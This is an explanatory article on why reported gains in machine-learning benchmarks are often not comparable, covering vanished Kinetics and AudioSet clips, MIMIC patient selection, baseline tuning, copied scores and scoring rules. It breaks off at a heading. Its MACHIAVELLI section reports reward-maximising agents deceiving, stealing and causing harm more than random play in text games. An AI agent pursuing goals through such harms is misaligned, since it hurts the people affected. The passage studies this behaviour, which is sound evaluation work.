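# Comparing benchmark gains across papers: training subsets, baseline tuning and numbers read from figures

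## What a reported gain claims and when two gains can be compared

In machine learning, researchers usually argue for a new method by showing that it scores higher than earlier methods on a benchmark, a fixed task with test data and a scoring rule. The earlier or simpler method is the baseline. The reported gain is the difference between the two scores, and it is often the main evidence that the new method is worth using. According to *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018), when a paper reports such a "win", it implies that the difference in performance has to do with the paper's innovation.

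The subtraction shows only that one number is larger. Whether the new idea made it larger depends on what else differed between the two experiments, and usually something did.

### One score on one benchmark

CIFAR-10 is an image classification benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs, each labelled with one of ten classes such as ship, frog or truck. Its makers split the photographs into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A researcher trains a neural network by adjusting its weights (the internal numbers that determine its answers) until its answers mostly match the labels on the training images. The researcher then runs the network on the test images and counts the correct answers. If the network gets 8,200 of the 10,000 right, its accuracy is 82.0%. One percentage point of accuracy is therefore 100 test photographs.

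Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Nobody knows the best values in advance, so researchers try several configurations and keep the one that does best on images held back from the training data. The tuning budget is the number of configurations they try, or the computing power they use to try them.

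Two models described as "trained on CIFAR-10" may have trained on different parts of it. One researcher may hold back 5,000 images and train on the other 45,000, while another may return the held-back images for the final run and train on all 50,000. The part of the dataset that a model actually trained on is its training subset.

Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and changing it alone changes the score. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 different seeds. The average accuracy was 90.70%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and individual runs ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. Two papers' scores could therefore differ by half a point because of the seed alone, even if neither seed was unusual.

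A later test found little support for Picard's view that the stable spread means some seeds are intrinsically better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and selected the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points, so their advantage was mostly specific to the images in the first half. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling and the choice of hyperparameters also change results markedly.

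### Where the baseline's score comes from

The new method's score comes from its authors' own experiments. The authors can get the baseline's score by running the baseline themselves, copying the number from a table in an earlier paper, or reading it off a figure.

Authors who run the baseline themselves control its data, tuning and scoring, though they may not use that control well. Copying a published score takes less work, and it is sometimes the only option because nobody outside the original team can run the older method. Copying is also common. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports that accompany language models. Eight of the 40 teams re-ran the models they compared against under one setup, while 22 took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Language models coded the reports for that study and no human has yet checked the coding, so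 the exact counts may be somewhat off.

A copied number depends on the conditions under which it was measured, and this can greatly distort a comparison. Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, compared new training recipes for image classifiers with accuracies stored in a public collection of models. The recipes that a search had selected using those stored numbers showed an apparent gain of 9.0 points, which became a loss of 3.9 points when the team trained the baselines afresh. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) advises against copying numbers unless the details of the evaluation are known to match.

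When an earlier paper has no table of scores, the fallback is to read them from a figure. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 57 papers that use SMOTE, a method for datasets in which one class is rare, as a baseline. Thirteen of them do not give a pair of scores for each dataset, only plots, averages or ranks. Readers can estimate scores from a plot, with some measurement error, but they cannot recover them from ranks.

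### Splitting a gain into its parts

A small piece of algebra helps to keep these differences apart. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, a study of how to make published experiments easier to re-run, write a measured score as

Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the expected score of an experiment run exactly as specified, D is the systematic shift caused by departing from the specification, and ε is random variation. Averaging over repeated runs with new seeds shrinks ε but does not change D.

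A reported gain is one such score minus another. To compare two methods, let μ stand for what each would score on average under one common set of conditions. The difference between the two μ's is then the effect of the method. Everything in which the actual experiments departed from the common conditions goes into the two D's, and it is convenient to sort those departures by kind. With one more term for numbers read from figures, this gives:

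reported gain = effect of the method + difference in training data + difference in test or scoring + difference in tuning or implementation + reading error + chance

A term is positive when it favours the new method and negative when it hurts it.

In an invented example, a paper reports an accuracy of 82.0 for a new method B and 80.5 for an older method A, a gain of 1.5 points. Some of the training images had disappeared from the web by the time B's team downloaded them, and the smaller training set lowered B's accuracy by 0.5 points. B's team also searched through far more configurations than A's team had, which raised B's accuracy by 1.1 points, since the best of many tries tends to beat the best of a few. They read A's score from a plot, to within 0.4 points. Both teams used the same test images and scoring rule, and averaged over enough seeds for chance to be negligible.

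| Term | Contribution to the reported 1.5 points |
|---|---|
| Difference in training data | −0.5 |
| Difference in test or scoring | 0 |
| Difference in tuning or implementation | +1.1 |
| Reading error | between −0.4 and +0.4 |
| Chance | about 0 |
| Effect of the method (what remains) | 0.5 to 1.3 |

Removing the known terms gives 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.1 = 0.9, with a range from 0.5 to 1.3 because of the reading error. So B is probably a real improvement, but a smaller one than 1.5. The two corrections have opposite signs, so correcting only for the larger search would give about 0.4, and correcting only for the missing images would give about 2.0.

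Chance variation between runs adds further uncertainty. If each score came from a single run with the spread that Picard measured, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.20²), or about 0.28 points, and falls within about 0.55 points of its expected value 95% of the time. Adding this to the worst-case reading error widens the range for the gain to between just below zero and about 1.9 points, so it is no longer certain that B is better than A.

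Real papers don't report the 0.5 and the 1.1, so somebody has to measure them with a controlled re-run, in which all the methods get the same data, code, tuning budget and scoring settings. Sometimes a single term is easy to isolate. Leis and Ma (2026), in *Scoring, Not Learning*, trained classifiers on photographs of cheese collected from the web under 998 product names. Merging names that belong to one base type, so that "orkney extra mature cheddar" becomes "cheddar", left 844 classes and raised accuracy by 4.0 points. When they instead added up the original model's probabilities within each merged class, without retraining, accuracy rose by 4.27 points. Retraining on the merged names then changed the score by a tenth of a point or less on average, well within the variation between seeds, so the gain came from the scoring rather than from cleaner training data.

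Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the scoring term. Having fewer classes to choose from only partly explains this, since random merges with the same group sizes gave only 0.68 points. The actual merges combined names where the model was already getting the type right but the exact product wrong.

### Why the parts add up only roughly

The terms of the decomposition interact in practice, so treating each difference as a fixed amount to add or subtract gives only an approximation, which works best when the differences are small. Suppose the larger search, which was worth 1.1 points to B, would have been worth 1.6 points to A because A is more sensitive to its settings. Leaving the reading error aside and using the full training data for B, B leads by 0.9 points when both methods get the small search and by 0.4 when both get the large one. Both figures are correct, because the method's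 effect depends on the tuning budget.

Interactions can even change the sign of a gain. Vysyaraju and colleagues tested a published schedule that gives different layers of a network different learning rates. With a base learning rate of 0.01, the schedule beat a uniform rate on two of six network designs. With a base rate of 0.1, it did so on five of the six. Two papers that each used one of these settings could report their results honestly and still leave readers with opposite impressions of the schedule. This is a reason to state the conditions along with the effect, and to be wary of applying a correction measured in one paper to another.

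Somebody choosing a model to use does not need the effect of the method on its own. They want to know which complete system does better, with whatever data and tuning went into it, so the total gain is the right number for them (provided the test and scoring match). A researcher deciding which idea to build on needs the first term alone. Türkoğlu draws this distinction and finds that the reports are much more useful to somebody choosing a model. The reports contain 73 claims to a new architecture or training technique. For 19 of these, they compare results with and without the new part at matched model size and data. For another 20, they give a comparison in which other things changed as well, and for the remaining 34 they give no comparison.

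### Comparability, reproducibility and contamination

Two results are comparable when every term apart from the effect of the method is either close to zero or known well enough to subtract. Comparability applies to a pair of results, whereas a single result is reproducible if other people can obtain it again. More specific definitions of reproducibility vary a good deal. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" when a different team uses the same experimental setup and "replicability" when the setup differs too. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, do not make this distinction and ask whether independent investigators reach the same conclusions from the documentation.

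On any of these definitions, two results can be reproducible but not comparable. Suppose the code, data and settings for both A and B are public. Anyone can then run A and get its score, and run B and get 82.0. This removes the reading error, because A's score no longer has to come from a plot. But the images are still missing and the search is still larger in every rerun.

*Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (Hayler, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) lists "not reproducible" and "not comparable" as separate faults in relational learning, the task of making predictions from databases with several linked tables. RelGT, one of the methods it discusses, has public code for every reported task and a documented tuning procedure, and its neural network baseline also has public code. But the RelGT paper compares a method tuned for each task with published baseline scores obtained without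 tuning, so the gap reflects both the new architecture and the tuning.

Teams in the same field also differ on what data a model may use during testing. Some freeze the database at a fixed cut-off date, while others let the model use everything recorded up to the moment of each prediction. Hayler and colleagues regard both rules as valid. On one database, where the test period runs for years past the cut-off, switching a model to the fixed cut-off lowers its scores by more than ten points on two classification tasks. Scores obtained under different rules would not be comparable even if the code for both versions were public.

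Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible AI papers at five leading conferences rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The estimate is rough because they inferred it from how many papers share code and data, using success rates from a small earlier study. Direct testing of recent work gave a similar result. For the ReproBridge study, people re-ran 1,463 results from 36 papers from 2026, and 70.3% of the published numbers agreed with the new measurements. The study checked each paper's scores for its own method but not for the baselines, so a paper could pass completely and still report a misleading gain.

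Contamination, a separate problem, means that test items, or near copies of them, have leaked into the training data, so a model can score by remembering them. For example, when Leis and Ma split the cheese photographs at random by filename, 60.5% of the test images had a pixel-identical copy among the training images. The model got 43.8% of those right, against 28.7% of the rest.

Contamination makes a score too high, but it cancels out of a comparison when it raises both methods' scores equally. If it raises only one, the increase goes into the training-data term. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public language models on four benchmarks, once with the original questions and once with paraphrases that the models could not have memorised word for word. The two rankings were nearly identical, and no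 model moved by more than three places. A model that had deliberately been given the test questions of one benchmark fell 17 places on it. The 47 models are of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, so the stability of their rankings may not carry over to newer models, and a stable ranking does not guarantee that the gaps in points are stable.

A clean test set does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a score free of contamination can still be uninterpretable if researchers do not report the testing software they used and how much effort they spent getting good answers from the model.

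## Training on different subsets of the same dataset

The training-data term of a reported gain is zero only if both models were trained on the same examples with the same labels. The training data can differ even when two papers name the same dataset. Some datasets are lists of web links, and the linked material disappears over time. Researchers sometimes filter the data before training but describe the filter too vaguely for others to repeat it. They may also deliberately train on part of a dataset, for instance to save computing time or balance the examples.

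When comparing models, the data from every stage of training matters. Many models learn first from a large general collection (pre-training) and then from the benchmark's own training set (fine-tuning). *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder* (Gong, Rouditchenko and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAV-MAE, a model that classifies video clips from sound and picture together. On VGGSound, a benchmark of about 200,000 clips, it reached 65.9% accuracy, against 64.1% for MBT, the best earlier model. The team had pre-trained it on both VGGSound and AudioSet, a dataset about ten times as large. With pre-training on VGGSound alone, accuracy was 64.2%, and the gain over MBT fell from 1.8 points to 0.1. MBT also had an advantage, because its starting weights came from training on labelled photographs, while CAV-MAE's came from training on unlabelled ones. Neither gain therefore measures the effect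 of the method alone.

### Videos that disappear from Kinetics

Kinetics is a family of video datasets for recognising human actions, such as pouring milk or stacking dice, with editions of 400, 600 and 700 action classes. Each example is a ten-second clip from YouTube. The makers distribute web addresses and time stamps instead of the videos, so if an uploader deletes a video or makes it private, researchers who have not already downloaded it can no longer get it.

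Three teams counted the surviving training clips in 2020. Stroud, Lu and colleagues (2020) used a copy from February in *Learning Video Representations from Textual Web Supervision*. Kondratyuk, Yuan and colleagues (2021) counted on 20 September for *MoViNets*. Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), who made the dataset, counted on 14 October for *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*.

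| Edition and release date | Original training clips | February 2020 | 20 September 2020 | 14 October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, May 2017 | 246,245 | about 225,000 (91%) | 215,435 (87.5%) | 220,033 (89%) |
| Kinetics-600, August 2018 | 392,622 | about 378,000 (96%) | 364,305 (92.8%) | 371,910 (95%) |
| Kinetics-700, July 2019 | 545,317 | about 541,000 (99%) | 524,595 (96.2%) | 532,370 (98%) |

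Kondratyuk and colleagues estimate that each edition of Kinetics loses about 4% of its clips a year, but the counts do not fall steadily. In October the makers of Kinetics found 4,598 more Kinetics-400 training clips than Kondratyuk and colleagues had found three and a half weeks earlier, and the later counts were also higher for the other two editions. Deleted videos rarely come back, so the teams probably differed in how they downloaded or checked the clips. A team's download date therefore gives only a rough idea of which clips it trained on.

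Kondratyuk and colleagues trained on the remaining clips and noted that this put them at a disadvantage against older work. Their best model scored 81.5% on Kinetics-400, compared with a published 81.3% for a model called ViViT. The comparison doesn't include the number of clips ViViT was trained on, and the validation set, on which researchers usually report Kinetics scores, had also lost 11.6% of its clips, so the 0.2-point lead is weak evidence that their model is better.

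The losses also affect comparisons on other benchmarks, through pre-training. Stroud and colleagues compare their method on HMDB-51, a smaller action dataset, with scores quoted from other papers. Several of the models in those papers were pre-trained on Kinetics-400 or Kinetics-600. The label "K400" in such a table refers to whatever copy of Kinetics-400 each team had.

Smaira and colleagues responded to the losses by releasing a new edition, Kinetics-700-2020. They collected new clips for the 123 classes that had fewer than 700, bringing each to at least 700. They then trained the same video network, I3D, on each edition. Validation accuracy was 58.0% with the old edition and 59.3% with the new one, and test accuracy was 57.6% and 58.2%. If both models were tested on the same clips, as the caption of the results table suggests, the new clips raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

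The new edition solved the problem of missing clips for people starting afresh, but it also created a second dataset with almost the same name. In *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022) write "Kinetics-700" for brevity but state that they mean the 2020 edition. Anyone who copied a number from their tables without reading that sentence could attribute it to the wrong dataset.

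### Ten copies of AudioSet

AudioSet, which Google released in 2017, contains about two million ten-second YouTube clips with labels for 527 kinds of sound. Its training set has a large unbalanced part, in which music and speech are extremely common, and a small balanced part of 22,176 clips, in which the numbers of clips per class are closer to equal. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). For each kind of sound, the model ranks the test clips by how likely they are to contain it, and the average precision is higher when the clips that do contain it are near the top. The mAP is the average of these scores over all 527 kinds and runs from 0 to 1.

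Many teams have downloaded AudioSet from YouTube and ended up with different copies. *AudioTagging Done Right* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) compares several audio models and lists how many clips each earlier team used, including the teams behind PANNs, ERANNs and a Conformer model. Further counts come from *PSLA* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021), a set of training techniques; *MAViL* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a competitor of CAV-MAE; *Masked Audio Modeling with CLAP and Multi-Objective Learning* (2024); and *Dataset Balancing Can Hurt Model Performance* (Moore, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), by a Google team that includes several of AudioSet's creators.

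| Copy | Training clips | Share of original | Test clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 2,065,161 | 100% | 20,383 |
| Conformer | 2,063,949 | 99.9% | 20,371 |
| Li and colleagues | 1,998,999 | 97% | 20,126 |
| MAViL, Huang and colleagues | about 1.99 million | 96% | about 19,000 |
| PSLA, Gong and colleagues | 1,953,082 | 95% | 19,185 |
| PANNs | 1,934,187 | 94% | 18,887 |
| *Masked Audio Modeling with CLAP and Multi-Objective Learning* | about 1.92 million | 93% | about 19,000 |
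| ERANNs | 1,803,891 | 87% | 17,967 |
| CAV-MAE, Gong and colleagues | 1,772,023 | 86% | 17,249 |
| Moore and colleagues | 1,728,000 | 84% | 16,591 |

The largest copy has 19% more training clips than the smallest. *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024), a survey, reports a narrower spread of up to 5% either way between studies, with about 18% of the clips unavailable by March 2024. A paper's year also doesn't predict the size of its copy. MAViL and CAV-MAE both date from 2022, but their copies differ by more than 200,000 clips, and the 2024 paper has a larger copy than CAV-MAE. Some teams were probably still using old downloads.

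The losses are also uneven across classes. The PSLA team counted 61 training clips for toothbrush, the rarest class. The frequency that Moore and colleagues give for their smaller copy works out to 46 clips, a quarter fewer, although the whole training set had shrunk by only 16% since its release. Every class has equal weight in the mAP, so toothbrush matters as much as music, which has nearly one million clips. However, the overall class imbalance hardly changed, so for most classes the main effect of the losses is a smaller dataset.

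### Patients who drop out of the sample

Teams can train on different subsets of a dataset even when the dataset itself hasn't changed. MIMIC is a database of anonymised records of intensive-care patients at a hospital in Boston, and researchers often use it to predict which patients will die. Before training, they have to decide which patients to include. They may include only adults, only each patient's first stay, or only stays longer than a day or two, and they may drop patients whose records lack certain measurements.

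Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in Critical Care*, tried to rebuild the patient samples of 38 mortality-prediction experiments from 28 papers. In half of the experiments, their sample was at least 25% larger or smaller than the one the paper reported. The largest gap was 11,767 patients. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they reconstructed every study accurately, so they may have misread some of the descriptions. But anyone else comparing a new model with those papers would have to rely on the same descriptions.

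These gaps are much larger than the ones in Kinetics and AudioSet, and their effect is harder to predict. Researchers generally select patients before dividing them into training and test groups, so the selection changes the test as well. If a team leaves out everyone who died within a few hours of admission, the model has fewer patients to learn from, and the test loses what were perhaps the easiest predictions. Another rule might remove the hardest cases and raise every model's score. Models in two papers could therefore be tested on quite different problems even if the samples are the same size.

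### What a smaller training set costs

When examples go missing at random, a rough calculation gives the likely cost. In many tasks, a model's error rate falls approximately as a power of the number of training examples:

E = a × n^(−b)

Here E is the error, n is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that depend on the task and the model. Suppose b is 0.3 and a model trained on all of the data has an error of 25%. Training on 87.5% of the data, the share of Kinetics-400 that Kondratyuk and colleagues had left, multiplies the error by 0.875^(−0.3), or 1.041. The error rises to about 26%, so the model loses about a point of accuracy without any change to the method.

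Smaira and colleagues trained I3D on Kinetics-700-2020 several times, changing only the number of training clips per class, so their results can be used to check the assumed exponent.

| Training clips per class | Validation accuracy | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| 200 | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| 300 | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 400 | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| 500 | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| 600 | 58.1% | 41.9% |
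| All | 59.3% | 40.7% |

Between 100 and 600 clips per class, the error falls roughly as n to the power −0.21, which is slower than in the invented example. With that exponent, losing 12.5% of the clips would raise a 25% error to about 25.7%. I3D starts with a higher error, so its error would rise more, by about 1.2 points. The curve is uneven, with an implied exponent of only −0.13 from 300 to 400 clips and −0.31 from 500 to 600. Smaira and colleagues report a single score for each size, so some of this unevenness may be chance.

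The assumed exponent can determine whether extra training data explains most of a published gain or only a small part of it. MAViL's best mAP on AudioSet is 0.533 and CAV-MAE's is 0.512, a gap of 0.021. Huang and colleagues credit their innovations for MAViL's better performance, but MAViL also had about 12% more training clips. If the shortfall from a perfect mAP behaves like an error rate with an exponent of 0.3, the extra clips would account for about 0.017, most of the gap. In the PSLA experiments, a network trained from scratch reached an mAP of 0.157 with the balanced part of AudioSet's training set and 0.372 with the full set, which is 94 times as large. Those results correspond to an exponent of about 0.065, and the extra clips would then account for only about 0.004.

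The smaller figure is more believable because it comes from the same dataset, although the network was different and the balanced part has a different mix of sounds. The difference between the training copies therefore probably explains only a small part of MAViL's lead. It matters more when the lead is small, as with MoViNets and ViViT.

Warnings about dataset versions are stronger than the direct evidence for them. In the CAV-MAE paper, Gong and colleagues write that different versions of a changing dataset might cause a difference in performance, citing Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues are mainly worried about the test clips, because a team could happen to download more of the badly labelled ones. They did not train the same model on two different versions of the training set.

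One result from Li and colleagues shows how easily other differences can outweigh the amount of data. They retrained AST, an audio model, on 1,998,999 clips with a somewhat different training procedure and got an mAP of 0.430. AST's original team had used 2% fewer clips (1,953,082) and reached 0.448 with a single saved version of the model.

### When ninety times more data does not help

Extra data doesn't always help, although the formula assumes it does. In *Weakly Labelled AudioSet Tagging with Attention Neural Networks*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained the same small network on AudioSet's balanced subset and on the full training set, which is more than 90 times larger. The balanced subset gave an mAP of 0.274 and the full set 0.268.

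A network trains on small batches of data. When Kong and colleagues filled each batch with roughly equal numbers of examples from every class, the full set's score rose to 0.317. Without this step, batches consist largely of music and speech, and rare sounds seldom appear.

The length of training probably contributed too. Every run had 50,000 updates on batches of 500 clips, or 25 million clips in total, which is more than 1,100 passes through the balanced subset but only about 12 through the full set. The difference between 0.274 and 0.268 is also small, and the full set was very slightly ahead on a second measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (0.950 against 0.949). The experiment shows that a huge increase in data can add almost nothing to accuracy if the mix of examples and the training procedure do not suit it, but it does not show that the small subset is better.

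In PSLA, the full set more than doubled the score, probably because the network began with random weights and had to learn everything from AudioSet. Kong and colleagues trained their network on features instead of sound recordings. These features were lists of numbers computed from each clip by another network, which had already learned from 70 million other clips, so their own network had much less left to learn. For bagpipes, for example, going from 60 training clips to 1,715 raised the average precision only from 0.873 to 0.884.

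Another PSLA experiment supports this explanation. Gong and colleagues repeated the training with a network that had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset.

| Starting point | Balanced subset | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.157 | 0.372 |
| Pre-training on photographs | 0.239 | 0.394 |
| Gain from pre-training | 0.082 | 0.022 |

Pre-training reduced the advantage of the full set from 0.215 to 0.155. The table shows that a method's effect can depend on the training subset, as it can on the tuning budget. The gain from pre-training is nearly four times as large on the balanced subset as on the full set, so two careful research teams could test it on "AudioSet" and report relative gains of 52% and 6% over their baselines.

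### When the choice of data is the method

Some researchers test the choice of training data itself. They may propose a rule for picking the most useful examples, and claim that a model trained on them does better or learns faster. The difference in training data is then part of the method's effect, so subtracting it would be a mistake. Everything else should stay fixed, including the number of examples. The natural baseline is a random subset of the same size, because a comparison with the full dataset mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of having less data.

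*Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) fully explains how the team chose 500,000 AudioSet clips for a larger mixed collection without letting AudioSet dominate it. Each kind of sound got a weight equal to one divided by the number of clips that contain it. A clip's weight was the sum of the weights of its sounds, and the team kept the 500,000 clips with the highest weights. This rule favors clips with rare sounds or many sounds. A sound found in 100 clips adds 0.01 to a clip's weight, and one found in a million adds 0.000001.

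The rule is exact, but applying it again would not necessarily give the same subset. The team applied it to the 1,772,023 clips it had been able to download, and another team with a different copy of the dataset would be choosing from different clips. To reproduce the selection, that team would need the list of chosen clips as well as the rule.

A team can also change the mix by repeating rare examples, without removing any. Moore and colleagues tested different degrees of repetition on AudioSet. Full balancing, in which the rarest clips appear thousands of times as often as the most common ones, raised the mAP from 0.421 to 0.435 on the public test clips. On a larger test collection that included unpublished clips, it lowered the mAP from 0.330 to 0.325. Milder balancing helped slightly on both.

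They also noticed that balancing speeds up training. The balanced run reached its best validation score after 33 million examples, and the unbalanced run after 104 million. This may explain why the PSLA team found a much larger benefit from balancing. Removing it lowered mAP by 0.083 in the PSLA team's experiment and by 0.014 in the Google experiment. Moore and colleagues suggest that the PSLA team, which trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, stopped the unbalanced run too early. If so, most of the apparent benefit of a better data mix came from faster learning and would have disappeared with longer training.

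### Partial fixes

The simplest remedy for disappearing data is a mirror, a stored copy of the files that everybody downloads. *FSD50K* (2020) describes a dataset of 51,197 sound clips that has had this advantage from the start, because its makers put the recordings themselves on the research archive Zenodo. Mirroring YouTube videos is harder. Copyright may forbid it, and some uploaders removed their videos because they no longer wanted people to use them. The CAV-MAE team says it does not use videos that users have removed. A mirror also can't include files that disappeared before somebody made it.

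Google offers a partial substitute for a mirror of AudioSet. Its archive of the features that Kong and colleagues used remains available after the videos have gone. Teams whose methods can work with these features can all train on the same data, but models that need the original sound still depend on YouTube.

Releasing clip identifiers is easier than sharing the clips themselves and raises fewer legal problems. Gong and colleagues published the identifiers of all the training and test clips in their CAV-MAE experiments. Others can't recover deleted videos from such a list, but with lists for two copies of a dataset they can work out exactly which clips the copies share. Clip counts give only a range. The PSLA copy has 1,953,082 training clips and the CAV-MAE copy 1,772,023, out of an original 2,065,161, so they share at least 1,953,082 + 1,772,023 − 2,065,161 = 1,659,944 clips and at most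 1,772,023. With both lists, one could find the exact number and see which sounds the missing clips contain.

Similar clip counts don't show that two papers used the same data, though researchers sometimes assume they do. PSLA reports downloading about 94% of the test clips, notes that this is consistent with earlier work such as PANNs, and concludes that the comparison is fair because it uses the same subset of the test set. But PSLA had 19,185 test clips and PANNs had 18,887, so the subsets were not the same. They may well have been similar enough for a fair comparison, but the percentages don't show that.

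If the test clips differ, researchers can score all the models on the clips that every team still has. They need the trained models or their answers for each clip, but they don't need to retrain anything. Moore and colleagues did something close to this when they ran the published AST model on the 16,591 test clips left in their copy. They measured an mAP of 0.4505, compared with the reported 0.450, so the missing clips made no visible difference. This method doesn't correct for differences in training data, since a model that learned from extra clips keeps that advantage on any test.

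Retraining the models on the same clips removes the training difference. Kondratyuk and colleagues did this for part of their comparison on Kinetics-600. They trained an older network, MobileNetV3, with their own setup, so its score and those of their new models came from the same surviving videos. If retraining is too expensive, as it can be for large models, a team can at least publish its list of clips so that a later team can train on those still available.

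## Different test sets, metrics and scoring settings under one benchmark name

Two models trained on the same examples can get scores on the same benchmark that are not comparable, because the teams tested them differently. The benchmark's maintainers may release a corrected version, a team may run only some of the items, and two teams may summarise the same answers with different metrics. Papers on neural network pruning, for example, measure compression in several incompatible ways, and some papers on mathematical reasoning test on MATH while others use MATH-500, a selection of 500 of its questions. Even if the items and the metric match, the teams may have used different prompts, limits on answer length or other scoring settings. All of these differences go into the test-or-scoring term of a reported gain.

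### Two rules and a corrected task

RelBench is a benchmark for relational learning. Its most widely used part has 21 forecasting tasks on seven databases. In August 2026 Hayler and colleagues released RelArena, software that runs competing methods on these tasks under one set of rules. They wrote it partly because papers reporting RelBench results differ in whether they freeze the database at a fixed date during testing.

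On six of the seven databases the two rules amount to the same thing, because every test case falls on the cut-off date itself. The exception is a database of Formula 1 results, whose test cases span three to six years. Besides costing a model more than ten points on the two classification tasks there, the fixed date raises its error on the regression task by over 40%. (The points are ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50 out of 100.)

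The choice of rule affects only one of the seven databases, but it can noticeably change the average over the 12 classification tasks, which is what papers usually report. A ten-point change on two of those tasks moves the average by 20/12, or about 1.7 points. In RelArena's results, the two leading methods, TabPFN-Rel and RT-PluRel, average 77.3 and 76.2, so the choice of rule could reverse their order on this measure.

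The data also changed for one task, in which a model predicts which users will ignore invitations to events. The original version gave models information from after the prediction date, and the maintainers regenerated its labels in early 2026. Hayler and colleagues re-ran the affected methods on the corrected task and got scores two to six points lower than the published ones. A new method tested on the corrected task is therefore at a disadvantage of two to six points when it is compared with a baseline score copied from an older paper.

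The choice of metric can change which method wins even when the individual scores are undisputed. For the nine regression tasks, Hayler and colleagues found eight ways of averaging in the literature. Some papers average the raw errors, although a typical error is around 50 on one task and 0.04 on another. Others first divide each error by that of a reference model. In RelArena's results, a method called RDBLearn beats RelGNN on the raw average (12.5 against 13.2), but RelGNN wins when errors are divided by those of GraphSAGE, a standard neural network baseline (1.044 against 1.065). Three tasks with numerically large errors determine almost all of the raw average, and RDBLearn does at least as well as RelGNN on all three. Dividing gives more weight to the other tasks, including one about clinical trials where RDBLearn's error is 43% higher than RelGNN's. Several papers also leave out three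 to six of the 21 tasks, sometimes without giving a reason.

Hayler and colleagues compared published results with their own re-runs using Elo ratings on one scale, which combine wins and losses on individual tasks into a single number. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. In the re-run, RelGNN fell from 1949 to 1503 and RelGT from 1806 to 1605, while GraphSAGE rose from 1691 to 1714. Both newer methods therefore beat GraphSAGE on published numbers but lost to it in the re-run. The falls may partly reflect the re-run rather than exaggeration in the published results, because the team gave RelGNN a limited search for good settings and had to rebuild its missing training code. The team's employer also makes TabPFN-Rel, which ranks first among the methods with standardised tuning. The team declares this conflict of interest and has released the code for others to check.

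### Thirty games out of 134

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether AI agents behave unethically in pursuit of a goal. It contains 134 text adventures in which the player repeatedly chooses from a list of actions. Labels on the scenes record points, achievements and harms such as deception, stealing and killing. Harm scores are scaled so that an agent that picks at random gets 100.

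The benchmark paper averages results over only 30 of the 134 games. Pan and colleagues picked games in which agents trained to maximise reward behaved badly, meaning that points and harm were positively correlated. One of their main findings was that a reward-maximising agent behaves less morally than a random one. Critics object that the selection partly produces this finding, because it leaves out games where a high score does not require harm. They also say that the paper does not fully explain how the games were chosen, and that the code seems to contain only a fixed list of them.

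The objection holds for the general finding, because an average over games chosen for a conflict between points and ethics doesn't show how common that conflict is. But the 30 games can still be a good test of how different agents handle the conflict, since games without it would show little about that.

Critics also dispute the name "test set", because the reward-maximising agent practises on each of the 30 games before being tested on it. A language model gets no practice and sees only the current scene, so comparing the two doesn't separate ability from preparation. The name does fit some later work, such as *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained classifiers to recognise harmful actions in the training games and then used them to steer agents in the test games.

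Mujtaba and colleagues narrowed the test further, to the ten test games with the highest coverage of the harms they were studying, because training an agent takes several hours per game. On these games the reward-maximising agent scored 162 for ethical violations, against 100 for random play. Readers can't tell from the averages how much of any difference between the agent's score and a 30-game score comes from the choice of games. Mujtaba and colleagues also changed the language-model baseline, keeping the original agent's design but replacing GPT-4 with the much smaller LLaMA 2 7B.

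By 2026, the catalogue entry Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* described the subset of thirty games as the whole benchmark. The entry covers a new version for Inspect, a testing framework that the UK's AI Security Institute helped to develop, and gives results from June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 134 on achievements, a Qwen model with four billion parameters scored 122, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86, which is worse than random play.

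Haiku's low score may be partly due to the set-up. The two Claude models answered through Inspect's own multiple-choice system, but the Qwen model did not. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, by the developer of the new version, reports that each model played each game only once and that Haiku almost always began to reason aloud when told to output just a number. The developer also found that the original code picks an action at random whenever a model doesn't give a valid choice, so a model that doesn't follow the answer format moves towards 100 on every measure, whatever its ethics. A further model, Claude Opus, played only 24 of the 30 games because the developer's credits ran out.

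### How much thirty questions can show

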